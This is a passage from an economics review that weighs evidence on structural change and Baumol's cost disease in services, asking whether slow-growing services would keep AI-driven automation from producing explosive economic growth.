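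Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, reached a compatible conclusion by looking at the past. Its *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth*, published in March 2026, uses an eight-sector model to calculate how much a permanent 1% rise in one sector's TFP would eventually add to the whole economy's labour productivity. It compares the economic structures of 1970 and 2020 in the four largest euro area countries. A gain in manufacturing now adds less than it did, because other industries buy fewer of their inputs from manufacturers and households spend less on manufactured products. A gain in the services examined, which include information technology and professional services, generally adds more than it did.

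The same is true of losses, and TFP in these services fell between 1999 and 2019 in Germany, Italy and Spain. In the United States it rose faster than in any of the four, mainly because of information and communication. The Bundesbank analysis makes no projection, but it supports the view that a large services sector is a problem mainly where productivity in services fails to grow. Duernecker and colleagues' result for the United States may therefore not hold in other rich countries where services productivity grows more slowly.

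### What changes when investment enters the model

The three-sector model has no investment, so it leaves out structural change in the production of capital such as buildings, machines and software. Two recent studies find that this omission matters.

Sen (2024) modelled consumption and investment separately in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, using detailed US industry data. In investment, services have become cheaper relative to goods and their quantity has grown substantially, which suggests that goods and services are substitutes in investment. Earlier studies had treated them as complements. The mix of industries helps explain the difference. Construction, whose productivity has hardly grown, accounts for a large part of the goods used in investment but very little of consumption. Fast-growing services are also more important in investment.

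Sen's model implies that, in the long run, slow-growing services take over consumption and fast-growing services take over investment. The shift in consumption is more pessimistic than the projection of Duernecker and colleagues, in which the mix of services stays roughly constant. But capital keeps getting cheaper relative to consumption, which helps every industry that uses it.

Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2026), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, estimated how such changes affect growth. They divided both goods and services by whether buyers use them for consumption, for investment or as intermediate inputs, which other firms use up in production. Relative to goods, services became more expensive in consumption and as intermediate inputs but cheaper in investment, where they are mostly software and research. This does not show up in ordinary price indexes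 for services because only about 5% of services output goes to investment.

In Gaggl and colleagues' calibrated model, goods and services are complements in consumption and intermediate inputs, so spending in those categories shifts towards slower-growing producers, whereas in investment they are substitutes, so spending shifts towards faster-growing producers. Gaggl and colleagues estimate that the shift within investment produced about a fifth of US growth in GDP per worker between 2000 and 2019.

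They then assumed that each kind of producer's TFP would keep growing at its average rate for 2010–2020. Under this assumption, growth in GDP per worker rises from 0.66% in 2032 to 0.87% in 2070, because the shift within investment more than offsets the cost disease elsewhere. These rates are not directly comparable with those of Duernecker and colleagues, who adjust labour for skill, but theirs slowly decline instead of rising.

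The acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between goods and services in investment. When Gaggl and colleagues set that elasticity to 1 or 0, as many models do, growth is lower throughout and declines over time. The acceleration also depends on software and research continuing to improve as quickly as they did in the 2010s. That improvement is measured with price indexes, which have to separate increases in software quality from increases in price.

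## Would slow services stop AI from causing explosive growth?

The projections to 2089 leave out AI, which could make some sectors grow far faster. Writers on AI who think the slow sectors would then hold back the whole economy usually argue from Baumol and from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), for example, refers to both in its review of research on AI and growth. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) cites Duernecker and colleagues, but it is about the rise of services rather than AI. The Duernecker team's evidence is still relevant, because how much slow sectors would hold back growth depends on how readily people replace slow-growing products with fast-growing ones.

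### The case for a bottleneck

As an economy grows, investment normally adds machines but not workers. If AI and robots could do every job, investment could expand the workforce too, and the larger workforce could produce still more AI. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of growth and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if research were not automated.

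Aghion and colleagues agree that full automation can make growth explode, but their argument is about an economy that is not yet fully automated. In their model, output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automation gives machines more to do, but it also makes their output abundant and cheap, so spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100%, yet machines' share of income levels off at about a third and growth settles at a steady rate.

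Physical limits can be a bottleneck even when human labour is not. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face a physical limit on how much heat they can turn into useful work. Even if a superintelligent AI made some tasks infinitely productive, output would still depend on tasks that run into limits like this one.

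Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share $s$ of GDP, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. GDP then rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would add less than 1%. Automating all cognitive work, which they value at a third of GDP, would add about 19% (they give 18%). The result depends heavily on $\sigma$. At 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

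These are one-off gains. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. In the March 2026 version, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving as they have in American business since 1950. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year.

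Later figures are higher. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives 2040 as the year it reaches that level. That is still less than half the explosive rate, but growth in the scenario is accelerating. The most developed version of the bottleneck argument therefore implies that explosive growth would come late, and rules it out only if some tasks can never be automated.

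The simulations rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each one was automated, a step they call "heroic". By these estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation was actually half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% rate of human improvement by introspection.

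### The case against

Erdil and Besiroglu had already argued the opposing view in a 2023 review. They accepted that tasks may be complements, but pointed out that the last tasks to be automated would then be the most valuable. If AI took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow at first and extremely fast towards the end. Modest growth during partial automation is therefore poor evidence against explosive growth later.

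Erdil and Besiroglu also consider what displaced workers do. Suppose people keep 5% of tasks, AI makes the output of all the others unlimited, and the elasticity is a third. By their formulas, output rises about 4.5-fold if the displaced workers stay idle and 89-fold if they move into the remaining tasks. The 19% gain from automating cognitive work assumes that nobody moves. Jones and Tonetti's simulations do let workers move, so the criticism applies only to their one-off calculations.

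Even so, a large rise in output counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly enough. If people keep 25% of tasks, the same formula gives an eightfold rise, which would have to happen within about eight years to average 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might well not happen if AI were so unreliable that people had to keep a quarter of all tasks. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

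Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat AI like any earlier machine. In their model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, but real companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The model also has no digital workers that investment could multiply, and no separate process by which AI improves AI. These criticisms are reasonable, but Coey does not build a model with the missing features and admits that suggesting them is much easier than modeling them.

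Bayesian Investor traces nearly all of the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, with growth of at least 30% by 2040, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This argument goes too far. Growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is slow because people improve slowly, but a shortage of energy or land could also limit an economy without human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that these limits are distant, and estimate that the available energy and land leave room for output to grow at least a hundredfold.

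In a 2025 essay, Coey argues instead that low growth would not prove that little had changed, because a product that becomes almost free nearly drops out of GDP growth, however much people benefit from it. But Erdil and Besiroglu show that GDP rises exactly in line with people's wellbeing if the elasticity is constant and spending shares do not depend on income. Coey acknowledges that a large hidden gain requires something more, such as income effects or new products that statisticians miss.

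### A tenfold change in relative prices

The calculations below use the calibrated elasticities of Duernecker and colleagues to work out the effect of a much larger productivity gap. The calculations leave out income effects.

The bottleneck argument holds between goods and services, which are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.269. If services became ten times as expensive relative to goods, spending on services would rise 5.4-fold relative to spending on goods, and the goods share of spending would fall from 20% to about 4%. Robots that kept making goods cheaper would therefore add less and less to aggregate growth. Goods output growing by 30% a year adds 6 percentage points to growth at a share of 20%, but only 1.3 points at the lower share.

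The elasticity of substitution between stagnant and progressive services is 1.029, so if stagnant services became ten times as expensive relative to progressive ones, their share of services spending would fall only from 60% to about 58%. With the two household estimates of the elasticity, 1.23 and 1.51, the share would fall to 47% and 32% respectively.

Suppose AI raises productivity growth in progressive services to 30% a year while stagnant services stay at 0.33%. With a 40/60 split, productivity in services as a whole grows by 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 0.33, or about 12% a year. The next table shows how this rate changes as the prices of the two kinds of services move apart. The first row uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity between tasks to show what would happen if the two were strong complements.

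| Elasticity between progressive and stagnant services | Growth at the start (% a year) | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strong complements) | 12.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.029 (calibration) | 12.2 | 12.7 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| 1.23 (household estimate) | 12.2 | 16.6 | 20.7 | 27.9 |
| 1.51 (household estimate) | 12.2 | 21.5 | 27.1 | 29.9 |

If progressive and stagnant services are strong complements, growth falls towards the 0.33% growth rate of stagnant services within a few decades. With the calibrated elasticity, growth stays at several times its past rate, which is still far from explosive. If progressive services make up 40% of services and stagnant services 60%, progressive services would have to grow by about 75% a year for services as a whole to grow by 30%. Slow services can therefore keep growth well below the explosive threshold by remaining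 a large part of the economy, even if they don't come to dominate it.

Income effects would slow the shift towards progressive services but would not reverse it. In the calibrated model, if progressive services grew by 30% a year, stagnant services would have to grow by more than about 5% a year to dominate.

These calculations extrapolate the model far beyond the data used to estimate it. Duernecker and colleagues estimated the elasticities from a period in which productivity growth in the two groups differed by about 2 percentage points a year. Over 72 years, that gap raised productivity in progressive services about fourfold relative to stagnant ones. At 30% a year, the same change takes less than six years, and after fifty years the ratio has risen more than 400,000-fold. People may well run out of uses for cheaper telecommunications long before then, which would lower the elasticity.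 The later columns therefore only illustrate what a constant elasticity implies.

### Sectors and tasks

The two sides also measure different kinds of substitution. Duernecker and colleagues study how households switch between products, such as restaurant meals and flights, while Jones and Tonetti study how firms combine tasks to produce things. An airline, for example, cannot make up for missing mechanics by selling more tickets online, however cheap the website becomes. Households may switch easily between services even if firms cannot do without any task, so neither result refutes the other.

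Each model also assumes something that the other is meant to explain. Duernecker and colleagues take productivity growth in progressive services as given. If some tasks in air transport or telecommunications are hard to automate, those industries will not grow by 30% a year, and easy substitution between services will not help. Jones and Tonetti combine all tasks into a single output, so buyers in their model cannot switch to products that need fewer of the hard tasks. But a task can be essential to a restaurant meal without being essential to the economy, if people can spend the money on something else. Jones and Tonetti report that adding a layer of different products above the tasks complicated the model and gave many of the same predictions, but they do not publish those results.

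Aghion and colleagues use one equation for both situations. They describe its components sometimes as tasks and sometimes as goods, and consider both readings useful. The household data are relevant only to the second reading, in which the components are products that people buy rather than tasks within production. Under that reading, an elasticity below 1 fits goods and services but probably not the two groups of services.

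### Whether stagnant services would stay stagnant

The examples so far assume that AI speeds up the services that already grow quickly. But AI might also speed up stagnant services such as legal services, education, hospitals and computer systems design, where much of the work is reading, writing, explaining and diagnosing. Stagnant services are 60% of the services sector, so an extra percentage point of growth in them adds 0.6 points to the sector's growth, compared with 0.4 for an extra point in progressive services.

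*Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects AI's effect on 65 US industries, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest in work made up of manual tasks. It estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Because the gains are uneven, spending could shift towards the industries that gain least, but this Baumol effect is small if buyers substitute readily enough between sectors or if labour and capital can move freely.

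Filippucci and colleagues base their projection on seven studies of workers using AI, which found an average productivity gain of 37%, or 31% without the studies of programming. They assume a 30% gain on every task that AI can help with. They consider this cautious, partly because several of the studies measured time saved, which understates the gain in output. A worker who needs 40% less time per task can do 67% more tasks, and converting all the results this way raises the average gain to 57%. The experiments had all finished by the end of 2023, so they tested AI systems much weaker than today's. The projection's pattern across industries is probably more useful than its total.

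Kuusi (2025) reached a similar conclusion for Finland in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, using a model in which industries buy from one another. In the model, generative AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to growth from 2023 to 2033 if firms adopt it cautiously, and 0.44 points if they adopt it more widely. Services have large potential gains, and cheaper services also lower costs for the industries that use them. Kuusi concludes that AI could ease cost disease by narrowing the productivity gap between services and the rest of the economy. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because Kuusi applied American estimates of AI's effects to Finnish industries.

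Neither study describes anything close to explosive growth, but they suggest that today's stagnant services are a poor guide to where an AI bottleneck would appear. Restaurants, care work and building repairs may improve more slowly than law or software. Regulation could also preserve some old bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from courtrooms and hospitals without human supervision. They think such rules are unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic rewards for removing them would be enormous.

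### Demand for human service

Better AI can remove a bottleneck that exists because machines cannot do a task, but not one that exists because customers want a person to do it. Chess programs play better than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. Some patients and parents may similarly prefer human therapists and teachers, and Jones suggests that people may choose to value human work in the arts, music and sport.

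Erdil and Besiroglu think slow services are very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They guess that people would insist on a human for 5–10% of current tasks, and that the elasticity of substitution between products is about 0.7. Output could then rise at least 3,000-fold before human services held it back. Under much less favourable assumptions, with people insisting on a human for 25% of tasks and an elasticity of a third, output could still rise eightfold. They add that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

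These figures leave out income effects, which could make human service a larger obstacle. If spending on human service rose with income as steeply as spending on stagnant services does in the highest household estimate, a tenfold rise in income would raise human service's share of spending by about half, for example from 10% to 15%. That would lower growth noticeably but not stop it. The comparison is loose because stagnant services include many that people would happily buy from a machine, as well as those they want from a human.

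Much also depends on how good the alternatives become. Baumol recognised that broadcasting and recording had created close substitutes for live music. Coey expects strong incentives to invent more such substitutes as human services become relatively expensive, though none can be perfect for someone who values the human presence itself. Imperfect substitutes may still be enough, even if many people keep paying for concerts, as long as enough others switch to recordings when ticket prices rise.
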